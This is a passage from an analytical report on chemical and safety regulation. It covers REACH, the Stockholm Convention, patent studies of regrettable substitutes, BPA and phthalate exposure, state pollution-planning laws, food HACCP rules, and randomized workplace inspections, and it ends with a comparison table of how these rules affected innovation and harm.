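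In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all products containing asbestos. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

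Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The agency can now order tests without first showing a risk, no longer has to pick the least burdensome measure, and must reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American firms still imported, 35 years after its first attempt.

The EU's law on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) took effect in 2007. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) explains that manufacturers and importers must gather information on the properties of their chemicals and enter it in a central database. The duty applies once a firm makes or imports one tonne of a substance a year, and larger quantities require more information. It covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and a firm may not sell a substance it has not registered.

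| Part of REACH | What it requires | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms supply data and, from ten tonnes a year, assess the risks and how to control them | Process rule |
| List of substances of very high concern | Firms tell business customers when a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance | Compulsory disclosure |
| Authorisation | Nobody may use the substance after a set date without permission for that use | Prescriptive ban with permits |
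| Restriction | Firms may not make, sell or use the substance in stated ways, or must keep it below a limit | Mostly prescriptive |

The EU puts substances on its list of very high concern because they can cause cancer, damage genes, harm reproduction or build up in living things, among other reasons. The list had 223 entries in January 2022. Listing does not ban a substance, but it warns firms that the EU may later ban it by moving it to a separate authorisation list.

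REACH only partly shifted the burden of proof to firms, despite its reputation. A firm that wants an authorisation must justify it, but for a restriction the authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk. Between 2010 and 2020 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handled 36 restriction proposals. National governments prepared 22, and ECHA prepared the other 14 alone or with governments.

### Patents after a European listing

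Patent data can show whether a listing changes what chemists invent, because a chemical patent names the exact molecules it covers. Biggi (2024), in *Steering responsible innovation*, studied patents filed at the European Patent Office from 1990 to 2016 and measured how new and how toxic their chemicals were. ECHA adds substances to the list in batches, so Biggi used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares patents affected by a listing with others at several dates. Biggi gave more weight to unaffected patents that resembled the affected ones. After the list appeared, the patented chemicals became substantially more novel and significantly less toxic.

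An earlier working paper, *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation* (Biggi 2023), estimates the change in novelty using 3,120 inventions that included at least one of the first 44 listed substances. Inventions filed after the substance was listed covered 39.8 percent more compounds than similar ones filed before, and 23 percent more compounds that no European patent had previously covered.

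These numbers are provisional. They come from comparing earlier and later patents on the same substances, so a general trend towards longer patents would look like an effect of the list. The 2024 study's control group should deal with much of that problem. The working paper also reports an estimated rise of 0.23 in new compounds as highly significant, but with a standard error of 1.487, and the standard error and the significance level cannot both be right.

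Patents may also list more compounds for legal reasons. Firms often claim hundreds of variants of a molecule to keep rivals away, and a firm that expects to lose one chemical has a reason to claim more variants of it. The fall in toxicity is therefore the more interesting result, and it is what lawmakers wanted.

### Patents after a global ban

The Stockholm Convention, a highly prescriptive treaty signed in 2001 and in force since May 2004, banned or strictly limited 12 persistent organic pollutants. These chemicals last for years in the environment and build up in animals and people. Most are pesticides such as DDT, and the others include industrial chemicals and by-products of burning.

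Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, asked whether firms responded by developing regrettable substitutes, meaning replacements that turn out to be similarly harmful. Their method had five steps:

1. They used a database that classifies molecules by structure and function to find 283 chemicals related to the banned ones.
2. They collected every invention from 1965 to 2014 whose patents used one of those relatives, 21,305 in all.
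3. They ran the 1.8 million compounds in those patents through software that predicts toxicity. An invention counted as regrettable if at least one compound was likely to persist and build up in living things and was also highly toxic to people or aquatic life. There were 3,943 of these.
4. As a control group they took 5,323 inventions with none of these properties, from technical fields with few regrettable patents. Firms were unlikely to have developed these to replace a banned pollutant.
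5. They compared how the two groups changed after 2004.

Regrettable inventions rose by 2.74 a year relative to the control group, from an average of 1.83 before the treaty:

2.74 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 1.50, or a 150 percent rise

US filings rose by 4.95, or 135 percent, from a base of 3.67. The base of 1.83 is an average over the many combinations of chemical, patent office and pollutant in the calculation. It is not a world total, since 3,943 inventions over 50 years come to about 79 a year.

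The timing supports a link with the treaty, because the gap between the two groups did not widen until about 2004. The variation between pollutants also supports it. The rise was 401 percent for relatives of dieldrin, an insecticide, but only 12 percent for relatives of dioxins and furans, which firms have no need to replace because they are unwanted by-products.

However, the control group cannot show that firms preferred regrettable substitutes to safer ones. Biggi and colleagues found 11,624 inventions with safer chemicals, then removed the 6,301 in the same technical fields as the regrettable ones. They had good reason to remove them, because the treaty may have affected them too, but a safer replacement for a banned pesticide would most likely be among them. If safer inventions in those fields rose just as fast as regrettable ones, the treaty increased research on replacements of every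 kind.

The definition of a substitute is also very broad. Of the 21,305 inventions, 19,825 count as relatives of the termite poison chlordane. The companies with the most patents in the data include General Electric, ExxonMobil and the tyre maker Goodyear, which was probably not trying to develop a termite poison.

The sudden response in 2004 also needs more explanation, because most of the bans were decades old. The United States banned DDT in 1972, and most rich countries had banned or limited the other pesticides long before 2004. The United States has also never ratified the treaty, though American filings may still reflect worldwide demand. The rise in regrettable patents is probably real, but its size and how much of it the treaty caused are much less certain.

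Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations for firms' behaviour. Chemists know how to modify familiar molecules, and existing factories can make similar ones cheaply. Firms may also have followed the treaty's wording by dropping the 12 substances while ignoring its purpose.

### What predicted toxicity leaves out

Nobody could test 1.8 million compounds in a laboratory, so the software uses models trained on tested chemicals to predict which dangers tend to go with a compound's structure. Biggi and colleagues combined 34 such models and kept only the predictions that the software rated as highly reliable. This is a sensible way to screen many molecules, but it does not measure harm to anyone.

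Harm also depends on exposure. Suppose a firm patents 100 variants of a molecule and sells one. If the software flags two of the unsold variants, the patent counts as regrettable, although nobody will ever come into contact with those two. A toxic compound that the firm sells by the thousand tonnes also counts as one patent. The patent data therefore show what chemists were researching, but not whether people's exposure rose or fell.

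The definition leaves out some dangers too. The researchers acknowledge that their "safer" group could include chemicals that disrupt hormones or damage the liver.

### How both results could be true

The Stockholm study counts patents that contain a dangerous compound, while the REACH study measures how toxic patents are. If 10 of 20 patents in a field contain a dangerous compound before a rule and 15 of 45 do afterwards, a researcher could truthfully report either that the number of such patents rose by half or that their share fell from 50 to 33 percent.

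The rules also treat substitutes differently. The treaty named 12 chemicals in 2004, and a close relative was legal until governments agreed to add it, as they have since done for some chemicals. Under REACH, a firm must supply data on the replacement too, and the criteria for listing are public, so a chemist who swaps one reproductive toxin for another can expect the second to be listed as well. This difference might make REACH better at steering research than a ban on named substances, which would fit both results.

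This remains a hypothesis because the studies cover different chemicals, patent offices and years, and use different control groups. Researchers could test it by applying the same toxicity measure and the same kind of control group to both rules.

### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

The replacement of bisphenol A (BPA) with bisphenol S (BPS) is the best-known case of regrettable substitution. Manufacturers used BPA to harden plastics, line food cans and develop the print on till receipts, but it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Many firms switched to BPS, a close relative that seemed less toxic. Biggi and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Trasande, which reported that BPS is as oestrogenic as BPA and as toxic to embryos.

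European law followed the substitution several years behind:

- **2011:** The EU bans BPA in baby bottles.
- **2016:** It adopts a REACH restriction on BPA in the heat-sensitive paper used for receipts, with effect from January 2020.
- **2019:** The amount of receipt paper made with BPS more than doubles in a year, according to ECHA.
- **2023:** ECHA adds BPS to the list of substances of very high concern.
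- **2024:** The EU bans BPA in food packaging, with transition periods, and covers other hazardous bisphenols in the same law.

Suppose a cashier absorbs 10 units of BPA a day, 9 of them from receipts. After the restriction, the cashier absorbs 1 unit of BPA from other sources and 9 units of BPS from receipts. A study that measured only BPA would report a 90 percent fall in exposure. If BPS is equally harmful, the cashier is no better off.

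American urine samples show a milder version of this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regularly tests a sample of the population for chemicals. Calafat and colleagues reported in 2008 that the typical concentration of BPA in 2003 and 2004 was about 2.6 micrograms per litre. Lehmler and colleagues reported in 2018 that by 2013 and 2014 it was about 1.25, with a further 0.37 of BPS in adults. BPA had therefore fallen by about half. If the two chemicals are equally potent, the combined fall was nearer 38 percent:

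(2.6 − 1.25 − 0.37) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.38

This estimate is rough, because it adds typical values for separate chemicals and assumes that people had no BPS in their bodies in 2003. American law did little to cause the fall either. The federal government withdrew its approval of BPA in baby bottles in 2012, after manufacturers had stopped using it.

The Stockholm study's method would probably miss the replacement of BPA with BPS. It counts an invention as regrettable only if one of its compounds persists in the environment, and the main worry about BPA and BPS is their effect on hormones.

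### Restricted chemicals in people's bodies

Blood and urine tests measure exposure directly, so they are better evidence than patents of how a rule affected people. Lead is the clearest success. Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 percent, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Over those years the government removed nearly all the lead from petrol, and food companies stopped using lead solder in cans. The study had no control group, but a change that large and fast is hard to explain in other ways.

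Typical blood levels of PFOS, a chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, also fell steeply, by more than 85 percent between 1999 and 2018, according to CDC data. After discussions with the EPA, its main manufacturer, 3M, agreed in 2000 to stop making it, and the EPA then restricted new uses. As with automatic braking, a company's promise accounted for much of the fall. Manufacturers replaced PFOS partly with related chemicals that leave the body faster but also last a very long time in the environment, so the fall in blood levels overstates the gain.

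Phthalates, which make plastic flexible, are the clearest example of substitution. Zota, Calafat and Woodruff (2014) used CDC urine samples to track Americans' exposure to them from 2001 to 2010. A 2008 US law permanently banned three phthalates in children's toys.

| Phthalate | Change in exposure by 2010 | Permanently banned in toys by the 2008 law? |
|---|---|---|
| DEHP | −37% | Yes |
| BBP | −32% | Yes |
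| DBP | −17% | Yes |
| DIBP | +206% | No |
| DINP | +149% | No, but temporarily banned in toys that children can put in their mouths |

DIBP is nearly the same molecule as DBP and is also toxic to reproduction. The ban cannot have caused most of these changes, because it took effect only in 2009 and covered only toys and child-care products. Firms were probably responding to publicity, a similar European ban and customers who wanted particular names off the label. But critics of banning chemicals one at a time would predict this pattern. The EU later restricted DEHP, BBP, DBP and DIBP together, so firms could not comply by swapping one for another.

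A fall in exposure to a chemical doesn't by itself show how much illness a rule has prevented. Researchers know enough about lead to estimate how much a given blood level harms children's intelligence. For most other restricted chemicals, the relation between dose and disease is much less certain, and the diseases have many other causes. A rule could prevent thousands of cancers without visibly lowering the cancer rate.

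### Official estimates of the benefits

European officials have therefore relied on forecasts. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) adds up the estimates for 33 restrictions, including some that the Commission had not yet adopted. In 12 cases officials could put a monetary value on health benefits, such as fewer cancers and less asthma among workers. The estimated benefits in those cases were €2.1 billion a year and the costs €0.5 billion. ECHA's headline claim that benefits are at least four times the costs is based on these figures.

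All the restrictions together cost €1.7 billion a year, so the headline ratio leaves out about 70 percent of the spending. Most of the omitted spending, about €1.2 billion, goes towards keeping 95,000 tonnes of harmful substances out of the environment, at about €12 per kilogram. Officials did not estimate the value of preventing this pollution. Some pollutants do far more damage per kilogram than others, so the average cost per kilogram shows little about whether the money was well spent.

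ECHA chose cautious figures in several cases. For the four phthalates, for example, it left out possible benefits from fewer respiratory allergies. But the estimates come from the documents that officials prepared when they proposed each rule. Nobody later counted the cancers or asthma cases, so these are predicted benefits, not evidence that harm fell.

The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, objects to the method from the other side. It argues that ECHA's economists act as if benefits must exceed costs in money terms, which REACH does not require, and that putting a price on health is doubtful (EEB 2023). For the restriction on BPA, the economists put the cost of substitution at only 20 to 60 euro cents a year per working EU citizen. This is evidence that the restriction was affordable, but not that it did any good, especially since firms switched to BPS.

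The European Commission estimated that REACH as a whole would bring long-term benefits of up to €50 billion over 25 years. In a later review of the law, it acknowledged that nobody had since quantified the overall benefits.

The evidence that authorisation reduces use is better. According to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, ECHA found that the volume of chemicals used fell by 97 percent across the first 24 authorisations it reviewed. This fall was measured, but the figure does not show what firms used instead or whether some of the work moved outside Europe. ECHA also estimates that the uses it has authorised are worth €8.7 billion a year to the economy and cause €0.5 billion in damage to health, which supports letting those uses continue.

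### The cost to innovation

Firms must pay to register a chemical before they can earn money from it. Like the fixed costs of the GDPR, this should hurt small firms and niche products most. But REACH also removed an older obstacle to invention. Previous European law required tests of new chemicals once volumes reached 10 kilograms a year, while about 100,000 chemicals already on sale in 1981 needed none, so a firm could avoid the cost of testing by sticking with an old chemical. REACH applies the same one-tonne threshold to old and new chemicals and lets firms request exemptions for research.

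Evaluations of the net effect are weak. The European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, a trade body's summary of the agency's report on 2021 to 2025, describes a framework that improves safety while supporting innovation. Its evidence for innovation is that EU manufacturers still account for 45 percent of registrations of new substances, but that share could hold steady even if the total number of new registrations fell. The manufacturers' share of all registrations has declined, which suggests that Europe is importing more of its chemicals. Energy costs and foreign competition could explain that decline as easily as REACH could.

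Industry's figures have the opposite bias. *Economic analysis of the impacts of the Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability*, from the European chemical industry association Cefic, forecasts what stricter rules would cost firms in compliance, reformulation and withdrawn products, but deliberately leaves out benefits to health and the environment. Because it concerns proposed rules, it cannot show how REACH has affected innovation.

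Biggi's patent studies are more useful than either because they compare inventions instead of adding up costs. They suggest that listing a substance increased the search for new molecules. But a patented molecule may never become a product, and the studies do not count firms that left the market or decided not to develop a chemical.

### REACH in 2026

The Commission promised in October 2020 to revise REACH. The aims included better data from firms, simpler authorisations and restrictions, and tighter control of imports. It finished a first version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal panel for checking the quality of proposals, rejected it the same month. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially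 Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

The Commission will instead change the law's technical annexes, which it can do without a vote in Parliament. It could still ask for more data on chemicals made in small quantities, but compulsory registration of polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, appears to have been dropped. Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

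Compliance is a more immediate problem than the wording of the law. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 percent of the restricted substances checked broke the rules. Inspectors may have concentrated on suspicious goods, so these rates may not hold for the whole market. But they suggest that forecasts of benefits are too high where officials assumed full compliance, and that firms in the EU bear costs that some foreign competitors avoid.

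Bans have continued without the revision. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. Officials now try to anticipate substitutes when they write these rules. In April 2025 ECHA proposed replacing the authorisation system for chromium VI, a group of cancer-causing compounds used in metal plating, with a restriction that would ban all but six categories of use and set limits on workers' exposure and on emissions for those six. The proposal includes barium chromate, which firms might otherwise adopt as a substitute.

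The largest attempt to prevent regrettable substitutes is a proposed restriction on PFAS, the family of thousands of persistent fluorinated chemicals that includes PFOS. It would restrict the family as a group, with exemptions for particular uses, so that firms could not replace one member with another. Roswall said the proposal could still come by the end of 2026.

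## Rules that require safety plans

REACH requires firms to assess their chemicals but also bans some of them, so researchers cannot use it to isolate the effect of planning. Several American laws allow a better test because they consist mainly of process duties. The best evidence on these laws concerns toxic pollution. The evidence on food poisoning and chemical accidents is thinner and harder to interpret.

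### What the law asks of a factory

Consider a factory that cleans metal parts in a tank of toxic solvent. Under a typical state law on toxic chemicals, its managers must:

1. List the toxic chemicals they use in large amounts, and trace where each one escapes or becomes waste.
2. Look for ways to use or release less, such as a lid on the tank or a water-based cleaner.
3. Estimate what each option would cost and save.
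4. Write a plan with goals, and review progress later.

Some laws, unlike the one in Massachusetts, then require the firm to carry out its plan.

Food plants must follow their safety plans, which officials call HACCP plans (for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). According to Coglianese and Lazer, a meat plant that exceeds one of its own limits, such as a maximum storage temperature, must find the cause, fix it, take steps to prevent a repeat and keep the affected meat off the market. The Department of Agriculture does not approve the plan in advance, but it can inspect the records and act against a plant whose plan is inadequate.

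Rules on chemical accidents follow the same pattern. After a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American officials began writing planning rules for factories that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Under a 1992 rule, managers must work out what could go wrong at each stage of a process, write procedures to prevent it and make sure workers follow them.

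Governments differ on whether an official must accept the plan. Britain requires acceptance for offshore oil platforms, a rule it adopted after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 workers in 1988. Norway does not, although its regulator and the unions help write the plans.

### Toxic releases in 14 states

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturers' plants. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than the others did. They were also more likely to carry out source reduction, which means changing materials or processes to create less pollution.

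The fall in releases was about 30 percent, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), but after six years the difference between the two groups of plants had disappeared. If the gap had stayed at 30 percent for all six years, the laws would have prevented 1.8 years' worth of a plant's usual releases:

0.30 × 6 = 1.8

The gap may have closed because plants under the laws let their improvements lapse after completing their first plan, or because plants in other states later made the same improvements. In the second case, the laws led plants to improve sooner, and the improvements lasted. Bennear's result is consistent with both explanations.

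The comparison also depends on the 14 states being similar to the other states. A state that passes such a law may already have unusually strong public pressure on polluters, and that pressure could reduce releases without any plan.

### Plants that report on themselves

All the release figures are reported by the plants themselves. The EPA publishes them in its Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Writing a plan can change what a plant reports as well as what it releases.

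Suppose a plant has been reporting 1,000 pounds a year without measuring carefully. While preparing its plan, it discovers that the true figure is 1,300 pounds, and then cuts it to 1,100. Its reported releases rise by 10 percent, although it now pollutes 15 percent less. If it had instead found that the true figure was 800 pounds, its reported releases would have fallen by 20 percent with no change in pollution. Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, likewise argued in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

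A plant can also stop reporting by cutting its use of a chemical from just above the reporting threshold to just below it, while releasing nearly as much as before. In a follow-up paper, *What do we really know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

The number of pounds is also a crude measure of danger, since a plant can lower it by switching to a smaller amount of a more toxic substitute.

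### The later pollution studies

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, avoided much of the threshold problem by following nearly 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003 and counting only chemicals whose reporting rules did not change. They found that state pollution-prevention programs cut a plant's average releases by 11 to 15 percent a year.

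This looks like a smaller version of Bennear's result, but it concerns different policies. Bui and Kapon sorted the state programs into six kinds: technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, reporting fees and penalties for failing to report. None of these makes planning compulsory. Their estimate therefore shows that states can reduce pollution without ordering anyone to reduce it, but it is little evidence of whether compulsory planning reduces pollution.

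They also found that plants cut their releases more when many plants in the same industry, in other states, had access to advice. Being near those plants mattered much less. If information also spread this way under the planning laws, plants in states without those laws would have caught up, which would explain why the gap that Bennear found later closed.

Technical advice reduced releases only for chemicals that no stricter rule already covered. Reporting fees and penalties changed reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that plants respond more when regulators can check their releases.

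Bui and Kapon also found that about half of the releases in the register, by weight, are of chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act regulates, and that the register wrongly labels many of these. Researchers who rely on the labels may credit a state program with reductions that the Clean Air Act caused.

Whether planning can cut releases by as much as 30 percent depends on what plants do with their plans. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues (2015) studied 334,000 source-reduction projects at 21,550 plants. They compared releases of each targeted chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same plant and of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 percent in the year it began. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control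 had no detectable effect.

At that rate, a plant would need between two and four extra projects for each chemical to cut its releases by 30 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.29

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁴ ≈ 0.31

Some plants may have done that, but it is a lot for an average plant, especially in states that did not require plants to carry out their plans. The true effect of the planning laws was probably smaller than 30 percent, but Bennear also found that plants took up more source reduction, so changes in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

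### Food safety plans and illness

In the late 1990s the CDC estimated that unsafe food made 76 million Americans ill each year and killed about 5,000. Meat and poultry plants had to introduce HACCP plans between January 1998 and January 2000, starting with the largest plants.

Between 1996 and 2001, laboratory-confirmed infections in the selected parts of the country that the CDC tracks fell by 35 percent for *Listeria*, 27 percent for *Campylobacter* and 15 percent for *Salmonella*. But the rule covered the whole country, so there was no control group, and people also catch these infections from eggs, milk and vegetables.

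The meat rule, too, combined planning with a performance standard, which limited the share of a plant's samples that could contain *Salmonella*. Government tests on chicken carcasses show why this matters. About 20 percent contained *Salmonella* before the rule, and 11.5 percent did in 2002. A federal appeals court had ruled in December 2001 that the department could not close a plant just for failing the *Salmonella* limit, and by 2005 the share had risen to 16.3 percent. In 2006 the department said it would test poor performers more often and publish more results. By 2008 the share was 7.3 percent.

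Plants had written plans throughout these years, so the plans alone cannot explain the rise or the second fall. The department did not design its samples to measure national trends, and it changed several things at once. Still, the timing suggests that outside testing mattered at least as much as planning.

The clearest estimate of illness prevented is for fruit juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses outbreak records to estimate that the rule prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. Outbreaks from juice are rare, so a few large ones can change the estimate. The rule also sets a performance standard, which requires processors to cut the most dangerous germs by a factor of 100,000. Food plans may well prevent illness, but both of these cases tested plans together with a required result.

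### Accident plans at chemical plants

Since 1999 the EPA has required about 12,000 American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to submit risk management plans. A site must estimate how far a worst-case leak would spread, describe its prevention program and list its accidents over the previous five years.

The EPA counted 1,517 serious accidents in these reports from 2004 to 2013, or about 152 a year, and 488 from 2016 to 2020, or about 98 a year. The annual average fell 36 percent, while the number of sites fell much less.

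These figures are weak evidence about the rule. They begin five years after it took effect, so they don't cover its initial effects, and there is no control group of similar sites without plans. The sites report their own accidents, and the figures exclude accidents involving stock that some smaller firms moved elsewhere to avoid the rule.

A better-designed study covers Responsible Care, a voluntary program in which chemical companies promise to follow an industry code on safety and the environment. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005. They estimated that joining the program cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. In a companion paper, however, they found that members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity, rose by about 16 percent. One possible reason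 for the difference is that an explosion damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

This would fit the theory of process rules, which predicts that firms will carry out the parts of a plan that are profitable. But Responsible Care was voluntary, so the accident result may not apply to firms that write a plan only because the law requires it.

### Plans that nobody followed

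Metro-North, the second-largest commuter railroad in the United States, had a written safety program for many years. Between May 2013 and March 2014 it had five major accidents, which killed six people and injured 126. In the worst, a train entered a 30 mph curve at about 82 mph and derailed, killing four passengers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that Metro-North had barely put its program into practice. Aerossurance's *Performance Based Regulation and Detecting the Pathogens* quotes a passage in which the investigators called the program "little more than a paperwork exercise" and noted that few employees knew it existed.

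The regulator's own review shows what this meant in daily work. For the Federal Railroad Administration's *Operation Deep Dive* (2014), more than 60 experts spent 60 days examining the railroad. They found that managers put punctuality ahead of safety:

- Signal workers felt pressure to rush repairs, and track workers struggled to get time on the line.
- Officers who were supposed to test whether drivers obeyed stop signals did not do so on the main tracks, because the tests would delay trains.
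- Staff from the safety department did not go out to observe work and correct mistakes.
- Few workers came to safety briefings, and many hazards were easy to see.

No federal rule yet required Metro-North's safety program, but its case shows how such a rule could fail. The Federal Railroad Administration had proposed one in 2012, expecting that most railroads would only have to describe what they already did. The NTSB presumed that Metro-North's program would have satisfied the proposed rule. Metro-North was also breaking several prescriptive federal rules, including one that protects mechanics from moving trains, so poor management had weakened its compliance with those too.

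Canada already required railroads to have safety plans when a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The railroad had written its plan, called a safety management system, in 2002, and the regulator found in 2003 that it complied with the law. The regulator did not audit whether the system worked until 2010, when its inspectors learned that the railroad had never put it into effect, because managers were waiting for an approval that the regulator does not give. Investigators found that the system was still not working properly in 2013, although they listed 18 causes of the disaster in all.

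These two cases show that a regulator can accept a safety plan for years without discovering that nobody follows it. Researchers know about the two plans because of the accidents, so the cases cannot show how common such plans are.

### What happens when inspectors check

California has long required employers to keep a written program for preventing injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research institute RAND evaluated this rule in 2012. They found fewer injuries only at firms that inspectors had cited for breaking its specific requirements, such as training workers, fixing hazards and investigating accidents (Medical Xpress, 2012). Injury rates at those firms fell by at least 20 percent over the next two years, according to Safety+Health's *California’s IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*.

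Mendeloff called the rule's safety effects real but not very large, and thought they were not larger mainly because inspectors often checked only the written document. The 20 percent figure may still be too high, because if inspectors went to some of those firms after an unusually bad year, injuries there would probably have fallen anyway.

Choosing firms at random avoids that problem. California's safety agency used a lottery to pick some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had no inspection, using workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and their cost by 26 percent, relative to the other group.

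The lottery made this a stronger test than most, but it was not a full experiment because the researchers did not know which firms had entered the lottery and lost. They instead built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The department also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

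The same three researchers later ran a larger test with federal records that did show who had lost the lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by 3 percent at workplaces the lottery selected. Only about 80 percent of these were inspected, and there injuries fell by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

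A result this large would occur about 7 percent of the time by chance, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The estimate is probably a little low, because 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within three years anyway. Even so, the federal trial is better designed and much larger than the California study, so an effect of a few percent is more credible than one of nearly 10 percent.

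Reviews that include weaker studies find larger effects. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled research from Europe and North America, most of which did not use random selection. It estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury, with a margin of error from 3 to 43 percent.

These experiments tested inspections in general, and American inspectors mostly enforce specific rules on matters such as machine guards and falls. The experiments show that checking reduces injuries, but not how much it would improve a safety plan. The California evaluation comes closest to answering that, since it found benefits only where inspectors had looked beyond the written plan.

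*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a Canadian study, found a similar pattern for voluntary plans. Joining the program had only a weak and inconsistent link with injury rates, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer injuries that kept people off work. These firms may have been better run to begin with, and some may have learned to record injuries differently.

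### Innovation

None of these studies counted patents, new products or new firms. The closest measure of innovation is source reduction, and Bennear found that plants under planning laws did more of it. Some source reduction projects involve new technology, since the EPA's categories include redesigning a product or developing a new chemical to replace an old one. But the categories also include better maintenance schedules and clearer labels, so the measure mostly shows whether plants adopted better practices, and seldom whether anyone invented something.

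The inspection studies measured business results rather than innovation. Neither Levine and colleagues nor the federal trial detected any effect on sales, employment or firm survival. A company could keep its sales and staff while dropping a risky new product, so these results do not show that enforcement leaves innovation unharmed.

One of the main arguments for process rules, that they leave firms free to find better methods, therefore remains largely untested. There is some evidence that planning pays for itself at certain firms. In studies of state programs, managers reported that planning had helped them find cheap improvements, and large firms seemed to benefit more than small ones. Small firms also fared worst under the GDPR.

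## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases. The last column rates how well researchers could separate a rule's effect from other changes at the time.

| Case | Type of rule | Measured effect on innovation | Measured effect on realized harm | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Prescriptive and process rules | New apps down 47%; venture deals down 26% relative to the US | Breaches traded by criminals down about 60%; no clear change in stolen records | Weak for apps, moderate for the rest |
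| US devices, Class III to II | Premarket approval replaced by lighter review | New devices up 316%; patents up 141% | Reported hospitalisations probably up | Good for innovation, weak for harm |
| US devices, Class II to I | Premarket review removed | Patents perhaps up 63% | Reported hospitalisations down 61–71% | Moderate; reporting rules also changed |
| High-risk devices, EU and US | Premarket approval, with less evidence in the EU | 109 stents sold in Europe, 21 in the US | Alerts and recalls 2.9 times as common for devices approved first in Europe | Moderate; alerts are a poor measure of injury |
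| US car standards | Mostly performance standards | No good measure | 552,174 deaths prevented, probably too high | Excellent records, modelled counterfactual |
| Automatic braking (US) | Voluntary promise, then a performance standard | On over 95% of each company's new cars by 2023 | Rear-end crashes halved in cars that have it | Weak on what the promise added |
| Mirrors and headlights (US) | Prescriptive rule; performance standard | Mirrors still compulsory; adaptive headlights 16 years behind Europe | Not measured | Case histories only |
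| Stockholm Convention | Prescriptive bans | Patents on harmful relatives of banned chemicals up 150% | Not measured | Moderate; omits safer substitutes |
| REACH list (EU) | Disclosure, with bans in reserve | Patented chemicals newer and less toxic | Not measured | Moderate |
| Toxics planning laws (US states) | Process rules | More source reduction; inventions not counted | Reported releases down about 30%, but no gap after six years | Moderate; plants report on themselves |
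| Food safety plans (US) | Process rules plus performance standards | Not measured | About 500 illnesses from juice prevented a year | Weak; no control group |

Researchers have not measured both innovation and harm well in any of the cases. Rogers came closest with the reclassified medical devices, but had to count injuries from an unreliable database. Nobody has counted inventions under the planning laws, which are process rules, and hardly anyone has under the car standards, which are performance standards, so the table cannot show which type of rule leaves more room for invention.

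### Three European packages

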